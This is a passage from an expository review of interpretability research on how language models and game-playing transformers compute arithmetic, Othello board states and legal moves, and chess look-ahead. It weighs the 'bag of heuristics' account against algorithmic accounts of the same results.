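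Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. When they ablate a feature, its influence on later features in the graph predicts fairly well which of them will respond, with a rank correlation of 0.72. They also compare the effects of the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects are reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the directions of change, but the discrepancies grow considerably over the following layers.

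## Arithmetic rules in single neurons

Arithmetic suits circuit research well because researchers can generate thousands of prompts, each with one right answer and several known ways of getting it. Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find a circuit for arithmetic, then examined what individual neurons respond to. They concluded that the models use a bag of heuristics. Other researchers have described the mechanism for similar sums in terms of waves, helices or lookup tables, and it isn't obvious how far these descriptions disagree.

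### From four tokens to 3,200 neurons

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, the larger Llama3-70B, and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without giving any of them extra training on arithmetic. Every prompt has four tokens, as in "226 - 68 =". The two operands range from 0 to 300, and the answer must also be a single token. Division ignores the remainder, so 45 ÷ 4 counts as 11.

The models differ enormously in how well they do this:

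| Model | + | − | × | ÷ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% | 95% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% | 88% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% | 43% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% | 37% |

The averages apparently give more weight to operators with more prompts. The division column makes the two older models look better than they are, because the answer to half of the division prompts is 0.

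To find the circuit in each model, the team took 100 correctly answered prompts per operator and paired each one with a random other prompt. They then swapped in the activation of one component at one position at a time. If $r$ is the original answer (158 for the running example, "226 - 68 =") and $r'$ is the answer to the other prompt (38 for "21 + 17 ="), the effect of a swap is

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

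where $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after it. For example, a swap that halves the probability of 158 and doubles that of 38 scores 1.

When Llama3-8B answers a prompt such as "226−68=", its first MLP layer processes each number separately. One neuron in this layer activates for numbers above 100, another for numbers near 17 or 170, and another for numbers ending in 8, such as 68. Three attention heads then copy information to the equals sign, one from each number and one from the operator. The circuit worked just as well when the team blocked earlier positions from passing anything to the positions these heads copy from. So the vector copied from 68 doesn't need to contain anything about 226, and the subtraction itself presumably happens at the equals sign, where the middle and late MLP layers contribute most to the answer. Linear classifiers trained to read the answer from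 the model's internal vectors succeeded only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

This circuit has an average faithfulness of 0.96. Six attention heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needs 20 and still only reaches 0.90. The circuit at this stage includes every MLP layer, so the 0.96 mainly shows how few attention heads the model needs. Faithfulness is based on the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit. This ratio stays close to 1 if the right answer narrowly comes second, so a circuit could in principle score 0.96 and get many sums wrong.

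The team then patched individual neurons. In the middle and late layers, the circuit needs only about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of them, and stays highly faithful when the rest are fixed at their averages. Across pairs of operators, an average of 54% of the neurons important to either operator are important to both, so the team analysed each operator separately. For Llama3-8B, this meant analysing 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 per operator.

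### Matching neurons to rules

To see what a neuron responds to, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activation on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. Many of the grids show a pattern that a person can name. The team sorted these patterns into five types of rule:

| Type | The neuron activates when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | The result is between 150 and 180 |
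| Modulo | A number or the result leaves a given remainder | The result is divisible by 8 |
| Pattern | A number or the result fits a template of digits | 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | In subtraction, the neuron raises the logit of 0 |
| Multi-result | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | 4, 5 or 7 |

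A program then compares every neuron with every version of every rule. For neuron 12,439 in layer 24 and the rule "the result is between 150 and 180", it would go like this:

1. Record the neuron's activation on every subtraction with numbers up to 300 and a result of at least 0. There are 45,451 of these.
2. Multiply the neuron's output vector by the matrix that produces the logits. This shows how much the neuron raises or lowers the logit of each number from 0 to 999.
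3. For each subtraction, multiply the activation by the neuron's logit for the right answer. For 226 - 68, this is the activation on that prompt times the logit for 158.
4. List the subtractions that fit the rule. There are 4,216 with a result from 150 to 180.
5. Take the 4,216 subtractions with the highest products and count how many of them fit the rule. If at least 60% do (2,530 subtractions), the neuron gets the label.

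The program uses the logits only for *direct heuristics*, where the neuron's activation depends on both numbers and its output vector raises the logits of plausible results. An *indirect heuristic* depends on only one number, which isn't enough to determine the result, so the program ranks the prompts by activation alone. For example, neuron 10,226 in layer 16 activates on additions when one of the numbers is small, but the numbers whose logits it raises most include 922, 169 and 41, which have no obvious connection with small operands. Nikankin and colleagues think such neurons supply information to later layers.

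The program gave at least one label to 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator. A label is stronger evidence for some rules than for others. About 9% of the subtractions have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron unrelated to that rule would score about 0.09, and 0.6 is a demanding threshold. But the first number is even in half of the subtractions, so an unrelated neuron would score about 0.5 on that rule, and 0.6 could indicate a loose connection. There are also many rules to try, including 83 different remainders for each number or result. Nobody knows independently what each neuron does, so the team chose the threshold by checking for false labels by hand.

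The labels can be correct but imprecise. Neuron 1,647 in layer 29 is labelled "the result is divisible by 8", but the ten numbers whose logits it raises most are all divisible by 16.

The three rules that earlier singled out 158 as the answer to 226 - 68 are of these types. A result between 150 and 180 that ends in 8 can only be 158, 168 or 178, and of these only 158 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Nikankin and colleagues show a neuron that follows the range rule on this prompt. The other two rules are made up for the example. The team found rules of the same types in the model, but nobody has shown that neurons with these two rules are active on 226 - 68. Real neurons also add to logits instead of eliminating candidates.

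### Removing the rules

A label does not establish that the model relies on the neuron, so Nikankin and colleagues switched neurons off in two experiments.

In one test, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons with a given label. They then tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that didn't, all of which it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy fell by an average of 29% from 95% where the rule applied, and for most rules it fell less where the rule didn't apply. This is what we would expect if the labels are right, but the model still answered about two thirds of the prompts that fit the rule correctly without those neurons. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons fail to activate on prompts that fit their rule, and each prompt fits several rules, so neurons with other labels still make the right answer more likely.

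The other experiment removes many relevant rules at once. For 226 - 68, the program finds the rules that fit the prompt and its answer, 158, then switches off the neurons that best match those rules. Accuracy falls much more than when the same number of neurons with rules that don't apply are switched off. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer is enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

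These results are good evidence that the neurons matter, but weaker evidence that they work as a bag of heuristics. The program uses the correct answer, 158, to choose the neurons, and it labelled the direct heuristics partly by how much they promote correct answers. Removing neurons that strongly promote 158 should make 158 less likely on almost any account of how the model subtracts. A model that worked out the difference by one orderly procedure and then used hundreds of neurons to convert it into a token would presumably fail in the same way.

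Nikankin and colleagues also asked whether the model makes mistakes because too few rules apply to the prompt or because the rules that apply give the right token too little support. They compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts with wrong answers had more associated neurons on average, but slightly less total support for the right token, calculated by adding up each neuron's activation times its logit for that token. The team therefore favours weak support as the explanation.

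The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the difference is small and some difference is almost inevitable when the model outputs the wrong token. The comparison also leaves out how much the same neurons raised that wrong token.

Finally, Nikankin and colleagues asked whether the rules replace some earlier method during training. They used Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from many points in training. They analysed the copies at every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the last at step 143,000. The final set of rule neurons builds up gradually. At each point, the neurons that keep their rule until the end account for an average of 79% of all the rule neurons' contribution. Removing the neurons relevant to a prompt reduces accuracy at every stage. On their project page, they conclude that a separate algorithmic mechanism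 is unlikely.

That conclusion rests on Pythia-6.9B, which is bad at arithmetic. The fully trained model gets 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions right, and it does best on division, where the answer is often 0. A model that had learned a reliable procedure would presumably do better, so one would not expect to find such a procedure in Pythia-6.9B.

### Helices and clocks

Other accounts start with how the model represents numbers. A *Fourier feature* with period $T$ is a part of the representation that rises and falls as the number increases, repeating every $T$ numbers. With a period of 2 it separates odd from even numbers, and with a period of 10 it tracks the last digit. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found that a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on arithmetic uses these features to add. Nikankin and colleagues accept this finding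 but regard it as one part of a more complex mechanism.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for these features in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%, far above their scores in the table. This test used smaller numbers, and its prompts included instructions, which helped considerably.

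They model the vector for a number $a$ as

$$\mathbf{h}_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^\top$$

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a fitted matrix $C$. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, and the first term places it on a line. A line and one circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix.

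To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's vector with the helix's fitted vector for $a$, and measured how much the logit of the correct sum $a + b$ rose. The real vector for $a$ raised it by up to 8.34, the helix's vector by up to 7.21, and a standard statistical summary of the vectors with the same number of dimensions by only 6.13, so the helix seems to preserve most of what the model uses. The helix also did well on subtracting 23, but it did worse than the statistical summary on integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$. This suggests that the representation has some structure the helix misses.

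Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with a procedure called the *Clock*, which other researchers had described earlier in small networks trained on modular addition. Each number is an angle on each circle, and adding the numbers means adding the angles. For 36 + 59, it would work like this:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of the angles | What it says about the answer |
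|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The shorter periods are useful for getting the exact answer because they separate neighbouring numbers more widely. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, but 36° apart on the one with period 10 and 180° apart on the one with period 2. Without noise, the circle with period 100 should be enough to identify 95, with the line to rule out 195, but a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96.

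In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, which MLP layers 19 to 27 turn into logits. The evidence for a helix of the sum is fairly strong. This helix, with nine terms, sometimes captures the vector at the last position better than a statistical summary with 27 dimensions. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted waves in $a$, $b$ and $a + b$ to the inputs of about 4,600 important neurons, roughly 1% of the total. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted ones, the model kept about 75% of its performance.

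The evidence is weakest for the step that gives the procedure its name. Adding two angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ relies on identities such as

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in the model. They know what goes into layers 14 to 18 and what comes out, but not how the layers get from one to the other. They also say that the Clock could be one of several methods working together. The helix for the sum matters less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, which they suspect is due to its different type of MLP layer.

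### Two paths for 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to trace the same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The graph has two main paths. The first approximates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The second finds the exact last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give the right answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

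Lindsey and colleagues call the features that combine properties of both numbers *lookup table* features. In effect, the model has memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have. Unlike people, it does not add column by column and carry the 1. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described that method, presumably because explanations in its training data do. So a model's own account of its arithmetic is poor evidence about the mechanism.

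The graph also has limits. Lindsey and colleagues get satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they say that their examples are success cases.

### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from looking at the same neurons at different points. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a neuron's input, before the layer applies its nonlinear function, whereas Nikankin and colleagues describe its activation afterwards. If the input is a wave with period 10 in the sum, and the neuron activates only near the top of the wave, it will activate on sums ending in one digit or a few neighbouring digits. The matching program would probably label this as a pattern or modulo rule.

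One of Nikankin and colleagues' addition neurons in Llama3-8B looks much like a wave that repeats every 100. Its labels are digit patterns, and the numbers whose logits it raises most include 63, 163, 263, 363 and 663. Another neuron raises the logits of the numbers from 250 to 259 but not of their counterparts in other hundreds, so a repeating wave alone would not explain it.

Some rules, such as divisibility by 8, can't be expressed using only waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Those waves all repeat every 100 numbers, but divisibility by 8 does not (104 is divisible by 8 and 204 isn't). The neuron labelled "the result is divisible by 8" therefore needs information beyond those four waves. That neuron is from subtraction in Llama3-8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark make their detailed case for addition in GPT-J, so each finding could be right for the model it describes.

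The accounts differ more seriously about how the parts are organised. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of independent rules, although even these have some order, since indirect heuristics supply information to later neurons. In GPT-J, the layers that build a representation of the sum come before those that read it, and the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku also has intermediate steps. At least for sums of two-digit numbers, the evidence seems to favour several rules working in stages over rules that each contribute separately to the answer.

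It is still unclear how the middle stage works. Memorising that last digits 6 and 9 give 5 has the same result as adding 216° and 324° on the circle with period 10. A lookup table could therefore produce the helix for the sum without any trigonometry, and Kantamneni and Tegmark's results don't rule this out. The model's mistakes might help to distinguish lookup from trigonometry. A faulty table entry should cause errors for one pair of last digits, while imprecise angles should cause near misses for many different pairs.

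### Symbols, words and code

A model that has learned rules about numbers should be able to use them outside bare sums. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. One citation gives volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model has to predict the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the sum is again 36 + 59, and the answer is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

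Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this kind of reuse for neurons. They gave Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. The format greatly affected accuracy. Llama-3-8B got 75.4% of the multiplications right as symbols, 96.9% as code and 65.3% as word problems.

They ranked the neurons in the later layers for each format separately and kept those that ranked highly in all three. For addition in Llama-3-8B, this gave 784 neurons, about 49 per layer. Removing shared neurons quickly reduced performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only 100 to 500 shared neurons in each of the later MLP layers preserved nearly all of the performance on addition and subtraction.

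The team then took calculations that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failures for addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% for multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits.

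The copying experiment may show only that the formats share a way of writing the answer, not a way of calculating it. A linear classifier can read the answer from the model's later layers, so the copied activations may already contain the finished answer. Naganna and colleagues also cite Mamidanna and colleagues, who found that the attention connections that deliver the numbers in plain sums were not enough for word problems and code. At least the earlier steps therefore seem to differ between formats.

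Naganna and colleagues labelled the neurons using the same matching method and threshold, then grouped the labels into families, such as rules about the range of the result. A neuron can belong to several families. Only 30.6% of the labelled shared neurons had exactly the same set of families in all three formats. This share ranged from 53.9% for addition to 20.1% for multiplication. On average, any two formats shared about three quarters of the families. Both the 30.6% and the three-quarters figure are well above chance. The neurons do similar things in different formats, but a rule identified from bare sums may not describe exactly what the neuron does in a word problem.

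### Rules people can name and numbers in one token

The labels cover only the rules that researchers thought to look for. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge this, and would prefer a method that finds the rules without human judgement. About 9% of the important neurons in Llama3-8B have no label. Some of these may follow rules that are simple for the model but that nobody has named. A labelled neuron can also follow a rule that only partly matches its label.

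The other main limit is the tokeniser. Nikankin and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark, and Naganna and colleagues all used only numbers and answers that fit in one token. The methods children learn at school need separate digits, so these prompts are unlikely to reveal them. Gemma-2-9B splits numbers into digits, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that it must need an additional procedure to put them together. Even Llama3-8B splits numbers above 1,000 into several tokens, so none of the experiments on its neurons cover an ordinary subtraction such as 1,226 - 68.

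## When many local rules amount to an algorithm

The rules in arithmetic neurons are narrow, but so are the individual steps of many algorithms. Whether narrow rules amount to an algorithm depends on how they fit together, which is hard to study in arithmetic because nobody has a complete list of the rules. The board game Othello is a better case because the game's own rules are short and exact, and researchers have examined in some detail a small transformer that follows them.

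### A board inside Othello-GPT

Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if the new disc goes on an empty square and traps a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a variant of GPT that predicts legal moves in Othello. The version discussed here has 8 layers and 25 million parameters. Its input is a list of moves such as F5, D6, C5, and each of the 60 playable squares has its own token. It never receives the board. The training games consist of random legal moves, so the model can learn which moves are legal but not how to play well. The move it rates most likely is illegal about once in 10,000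 predictions.

To find out whether the model keeps track of the board, researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that read information from a network's activations. A linear probe on layer 6 classifies each square as blank, "mine" or "theirs", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. The probes are accurate on games not used in training. When researchers edit the activations until the probes indicate a different board, the model's predictions change to moves that are legal on that board, so later layers use this representation. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* reports that seven language models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, also learn the layout of the board when trained on the game.

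The probes show that Othello-GPT represents the state of the board, but the model could compute that state with either a short procedure or many separate rules. In 2024 a team set out to reverse-engineer how the model computes the board from the moves and the legal moves from the board. Their interim conclusion was that Othello-GPT is probably a bag of heuristics.

### The rule for A4

Blank squares are easy to identify because a disc never leaves the board, so the model only has to check whether a square's token has appeared in the game so far. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note from the 2024 study, traces this check to first-layer attention heads, which carry information about earlier moves to the current token position.

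A disc can change owner many times, which makes ownership much harder to compute. The study's main example is a rule about A4, a square at the edge of the board. When a player has just moved to A4 and the next two squares in line, B4 and C4, are occupied, neuron 421 in layer 1 activates and shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is a sensible guess because a disc on A4 often traps discs along that line, and any trapped discs now belong to the player who has just moved.

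A second note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, works out part of the mechanism. A neuron in layer 0, the first layer, detects the move to A4 and excites neuron 421. Another neuron in layer 0 suppresses neuron 421 if B4 is still blank, using information from three attention heads. There is presumably a similar check for C4, but the note doesn't trace it.

Playing A4 can also trap discs in other directions and leave this line alone, so the rule is sometimes wrong. The note checks it on 50 games:

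| B4 and C4 after the move to A4 | Games | Neuron 421 |
|---|---|---|
| Both theirs | 37 | Active, and right about both |
| At least one blank | 6 | Inactive |
| None blank, at least one mine | 7 | Active, and wrong about at least one |

In all seven games in the last row, the model's representation is correct by layer 4, so other neurons must outweigh the mistake. This fits the study's other results, in which the probes' readings for a square often change back and forth between layers before they settle.

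The evidence for this one rule is fairly detailed, but the idea that the model builds the whole board from rules like it is a conjecture. At the move where the researcher discovered the rule, it accounts for 20 to 25% of C4's shift from uncertain to "theirs". Two other neurons that contribute to the shift also push several squares in the same line towards "theirs".

### Patterns that make a move legal

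The evidence about the second half of the computation covers far more neurons. A move to G1 is legal if, for example, G1 is empty, F1 is theirs and E1 is mine, or if G1 is empty, F1 and E1 are theirs and D1 is mine. The study calls each such arrangement a *board pattern* and counts 1,036 of them.

The team treated every MLP neuron as a detector that reports "yes" when its activation exceeds a threshold. They then compared its reports with the patterns present in 60,000 board states. Their measure was the F1-score,

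$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of the neuron's "yes" reports that are correct, and the recall $R$ is the share of the actual cases that it catches. They found 610 neurons that scored above 0.99 at detecting a group of patterns, all of which make the same move legal. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 cover 75.2% of the patterns. With a threshold of 0.9, and without the restriction to a single move, coverage rises to 90.6%.

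The 1,036 patterns seem to include 76 for the four centre squares, which are occupied from the start and can never be played. If so, only 960 patterns matter, and the stricter coverage is about 81% of those. However, a neuron can have a high F1-score for a group and still miss a rare pattern in it. If a pattern makes up half a percent of a group's occurrences, a neuron could miss it every time and still score above 0.99.

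Ablation suggests that the neurons affect the predictions, but not all in the same direction. Layers 0 to 2 contain few pattern neurons. In layers 3 to 6, ablating one lowers the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and raises the others by 0.03%. In layer 7, ablating one raises the probability of its move by 15% on average. These neurons detect that a move is legal and then lower its logit. The team suspects that this evens out the probabilities, since every legal move is equally likely in random games. A label such as "detects that G1 is legal" therefore leaves out whether the neuron raises or lowers the move's probability.

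Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played. The move count is useful because, for instance, corner moves can't be legal in the first few turns and rarely are until much later. The team sees these "clock neurons" as a further sign that the model uses rules based on likelihood, but says it could not rule out a single succinct algorithm operating alongside these rules.

### A test that the rules failed

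*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a later LessWrong post based on a bachelor's thesis, tested whether neurons that follow simple rules are enough to flip discs. Each rule has the form "a line of *n* of my discs runs in this direction and ends at this disc of theirs", which is the condition for a line to change colour. The post counted a neuron as following a rule if, over 10,000 games, its activation averaged at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied.

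For each move, the author kept only the neurons whose rules applied and fixed all the others at their averages. If the kept neurons do the flipping, the probes should still decode the flips correctly. In most layers, the probes were no more accurate than when every neuron was ablated. They were more accurate in the later layers, but so many neurons there follow an applicable rule that the ablation left much of each layer intact.

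The author calls this mild evidence against the view that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, and "mild" seems right. The experiment covered one family of rules, tested the setup thoroughly on only one example, and may contain a bug, as the author admits. The rule for A4 isn't in this family and has a different form, since it depends on whether squares are occupied, regardless of who owns them. The failure could mean that flips come from looser rules, or from many neurons whose effects are too weak to reach the threshold.

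The same post found that Othello-GPT still predicts legal moves well if the last MLP layer receives only the output of layer 0 and of the last attention layer. Illegal top predictions rise from 0.007% to 0.061%. The pattern neurons in layers 4 to 6 therefore don't need to raise the logits of legal moves directly. Their output can apparently affect the model's predictions through the last layer's attention heads.

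### An adder made of unrelated checks

One reader of the 2024 study objected that an algorithm would also look like a bag of heuristics if a network carried it out in parallel, and gave a fast adder as his example.

At school, people add from right to left, and each carry has to wait for the previous one. A parallel adder works out all the carries at once. Write the two numbers in binary, with digits $a_i$ and $b_i$, where position 0 is on the right. A position *generates* a carry if both digits are 1, and it *passes on* an incoming carry if at least one of them is 1:

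$$g_i = a_i \wedge b_i \qquad p_i = a_i \vee b_i$$

Here ∧ means AND and ∨ means OR. A carry reaches position $i$ if some earlier position generates one and every position in between passes it on:

$$c_i = \bigvee_{j<i}\Big(g_j \wedge \bigwedge_{j<k<i} p_k\Big)$$

In binary, 3 + 5 is 0011 + 0101. Position 0 has two 1s, so it generates a carry. Positions 1 and 2 each have a single 1, so they don't generate a carry but pass on any they receive.

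| Carry into | Conditions joined by OR | With 3 + 5 | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | $g_0$ | 1 | 1 |
| Position 2 | $g_1$, or $p_1 \wedge g_0$ | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Position 3 | $g_2$, or $p_2 \wedge g_1$, or $p_2 \wedge p_1 \wedge g_0$ | 0 or 0 or 1 | 1 |

Each digit of the answer is 1 if an odd number of the three bits at its position (two digits and a carry) are 1. Positions 0, 1 and 2 each have two 1s, giving 0, and position 3 has only the carry, giving 1. The answer is 1000 in binary, or 8.

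Suppose each condition is a neuron and nobody knows the formula. An experimenter would find one neuron that activates when both last digits are 1, another that activates when both last digits are 1 and the next position contains a 1, and so on. None of them adds numbers. If the experimenter removed the neuron for $p_2 \wedge p_1 \wedge g_0$, the adder would give 0 for 3 + 5 but still give 7 for 3 + 4. These findings closely resemble the evidence for heuristics in arithmetic and in Othello, yet the intact adder never makes a mistake.

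The resemblance to the legal-move half of Othello-GPT is especially close. The rule for a legal move at square $s$ is

$$L(s) = E(s) \wedge \bigvee_{d,\,n}\Big(T(s+d) \wedge \cdots \wedge T(s+nd) \wedge M(s+(n+1)d)\Big)$$

where $E$, $T$ and $M$ mean empty, theirs and mine, $d$ is one of the eight directions, and $n$ is the number of discs trapped. A run of their discs plays the same part here as a run of positions that pass on a carry. Anyone who built a parallel version of the rule book would need a detector for each pattern, or for groups of patterns that allow the same move. These are roughly what the team found. The pattern neurons are good evidence that the model has no step-by-step scan of the board, but they hardly count against an algorithm.

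The rule for A4 is harder to explain this way, because neuron 421 is wrong in 7 of 50 games, whereas every condition in the adder is true or false for the right reason. The objection can also apply to messier circuits, with redundant parts and false branches that other parts suppress. But a designer would have to show that the suppression always works, and nobody knows whether the suppression in Othello-GPT is systematic.

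### One recipe for every size

The adder seems like an algorithm because a single procedure generates all its conditions. Computer scientists make this precise with *uniform* circuit families. A family contains one Boolean circuit for each input length, and it is uniform if a single program can take the length and print the corresponding circuit. For the adder, the program loops over every position $i$ and every earlier position $j$ and prints the condition that a carry travels from $j$ to $i$. The same program prints the 36 conditions for eight-digit numbers and the 136 for sixteen-digit numbers.

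Without uniformity, a family of circuits could use an unrelated trick for each input length. It could even solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, by storing the right answers for each length. Each circuit would exist, but no program could produce the right circuit for every length, because no program can solve the halting problem in general.

On this view, a fixed-size circuit is an instance of an algorithm if a short program generates it along with correct circuits for every other size. The program must be short because any single circuit belongs to some uniform family. A longer program could contain a copy of that circuit and print it for that size.

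Othello-GPT's board has only one size, so nobody can test the model on a larger one. Researchers would instead have to test a description of its rules, by writing a short program that takes the board's width as input, running it for a width of 8, and checking how closely the output matches the rules in the trained network. They would have to add each exception by hand, and if exceptions made up most of the program, "bag of heuristics" would be the better description.

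A short program could probably generate the rules in one half of the model much better than those in the other. An obvious program for the board patterns loops over the squares, the eight directions and the possible lengths of the trapped line, which gives 960 patterns for the standard board and 316 for a 6 by 6 board. The program would also need to specify which patterns share a neuron, unless we treat the grouping as an accident. The one good example of a rule that updates the board, the A4 rule, suggests that a short program would do worse on that half. We would expect such a program to produce copies of the rule shifted along the board, but the study reports that the rule does not generalise to shifted positions.

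Training a second network on a different board isn't enough to show that the rules amount to an algorithm. *othello gpt 0* (2025) describes a separate model with about 6 million parameters that plays on a 6-by-6 board and predicts legal moves 99.97% of the time. In a loose sense, the training code is a short program that produces a network for any width. But it uses examples to search for the weights, and nothing guarantees that the networks for different widths have anything in common. Complexity theorists usually limit the time or memory that the generating program may use, partly to stop it from doing the computation itself. A second model would be useful for comparing rules. If the same description, with 8 replaced by 6, fitted both networks, that would be much better evidence of an algorithm than either network's accuracy.

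It is unclear whether training favours such networks. Gradient descent adjusts the weights for one board and does not act on the generating program, so any preference for rules that share a short description would have to arise indirectly.

### No way back to earlier layers

Another reply to the study is that a transformer may be unable to follow a game of Othello the way a person does. A person updates the board after each move and uses the result for the next one. This takes up to 60 sequential steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers.

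Adding the earlier positions doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the model finishes computing the board in layer 5, roughly where the study finds that it settles. At move 20, layer 6 can then read the finished board from move 19, but layer 5 can't, and layer 5 needs it to finish the new board. A component dedicated to flipping discs would have the same problem. To work out which discs a move flips, it needs their current owners, which depend on earlier flips and so on its own earlier outputs. The earlier boards that the model can read in time must therefore always be less finished than the board it needs to compute.

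Othello-GPT's attention heads appear to pass on unfinished boards. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes heads that copy the colours of discs from earlier positions, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves where a disc flipped. At one move in the post's example, layer 1 starts with D3 marked as "theirs". The heads draw on the position three moves earlier, where D3 had changed colour, and correct the label to "mine". This account is an approximation, as the post acknowledges, and reproduces the colours that the attention layers write for 82% of occupied squares.

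Rules that are probably but not certainly right are a natural way to use partial results. The alternatives seem unattractive. If the model finished one half of the board before the other, for example, some layers would go mostly unused while the game stayed in one half. Using one general check for all squares might not save computation either, because a single pass would still have to repeat the check for each square.

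If this argument is correct, the lack of a step-by-step procedure in Othello-GPT is little evidence about whether training favours heuristics, because that procedure was never available. But the argument doesn't rule out every algorithm. Carrying also looks like it has to be done one step at a time until someone writes down the parallel formula. The participants in the discussion did not produce a similar formula for Othello's flips, and the one who raised the argument said he had not thought about it very hard.

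### Look-ahead in a chess network

Predicting legal moves never requires a model to look ahead, but playing well usually does. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) reports results for networks with hand-built weights and no search. Its Othello network won 86 to 88% of games against an opponent that did no planning, and its Connect Four network won over 99%. Both networks lost every game against opponents that searched even a little way ahead, 1,600 in total. Because these networks were not trained, their losses don't show whether training could produce a network that looks ahead.

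The chess engine Leela Chess Zero suggests that a neural network can learn to look ahead. Leela normally combines a network with an external search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) turned off the search and studied only the network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Its input is the current board, with one sequence position per square, so unlike Othello-GPT it doesn't have to reconstruct the board.

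They wanted positions that simple rules would get wrong. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move, and removed those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela failed to solve, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4 on the third move, counting both players' moves.

If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4. To test this, Jenner and colleagues made small changes to each board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched activations from the altered board into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the destination of the third move lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest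 effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

Attention head 12 in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, zeroing the single attention weight between those two squares lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. A probe also predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

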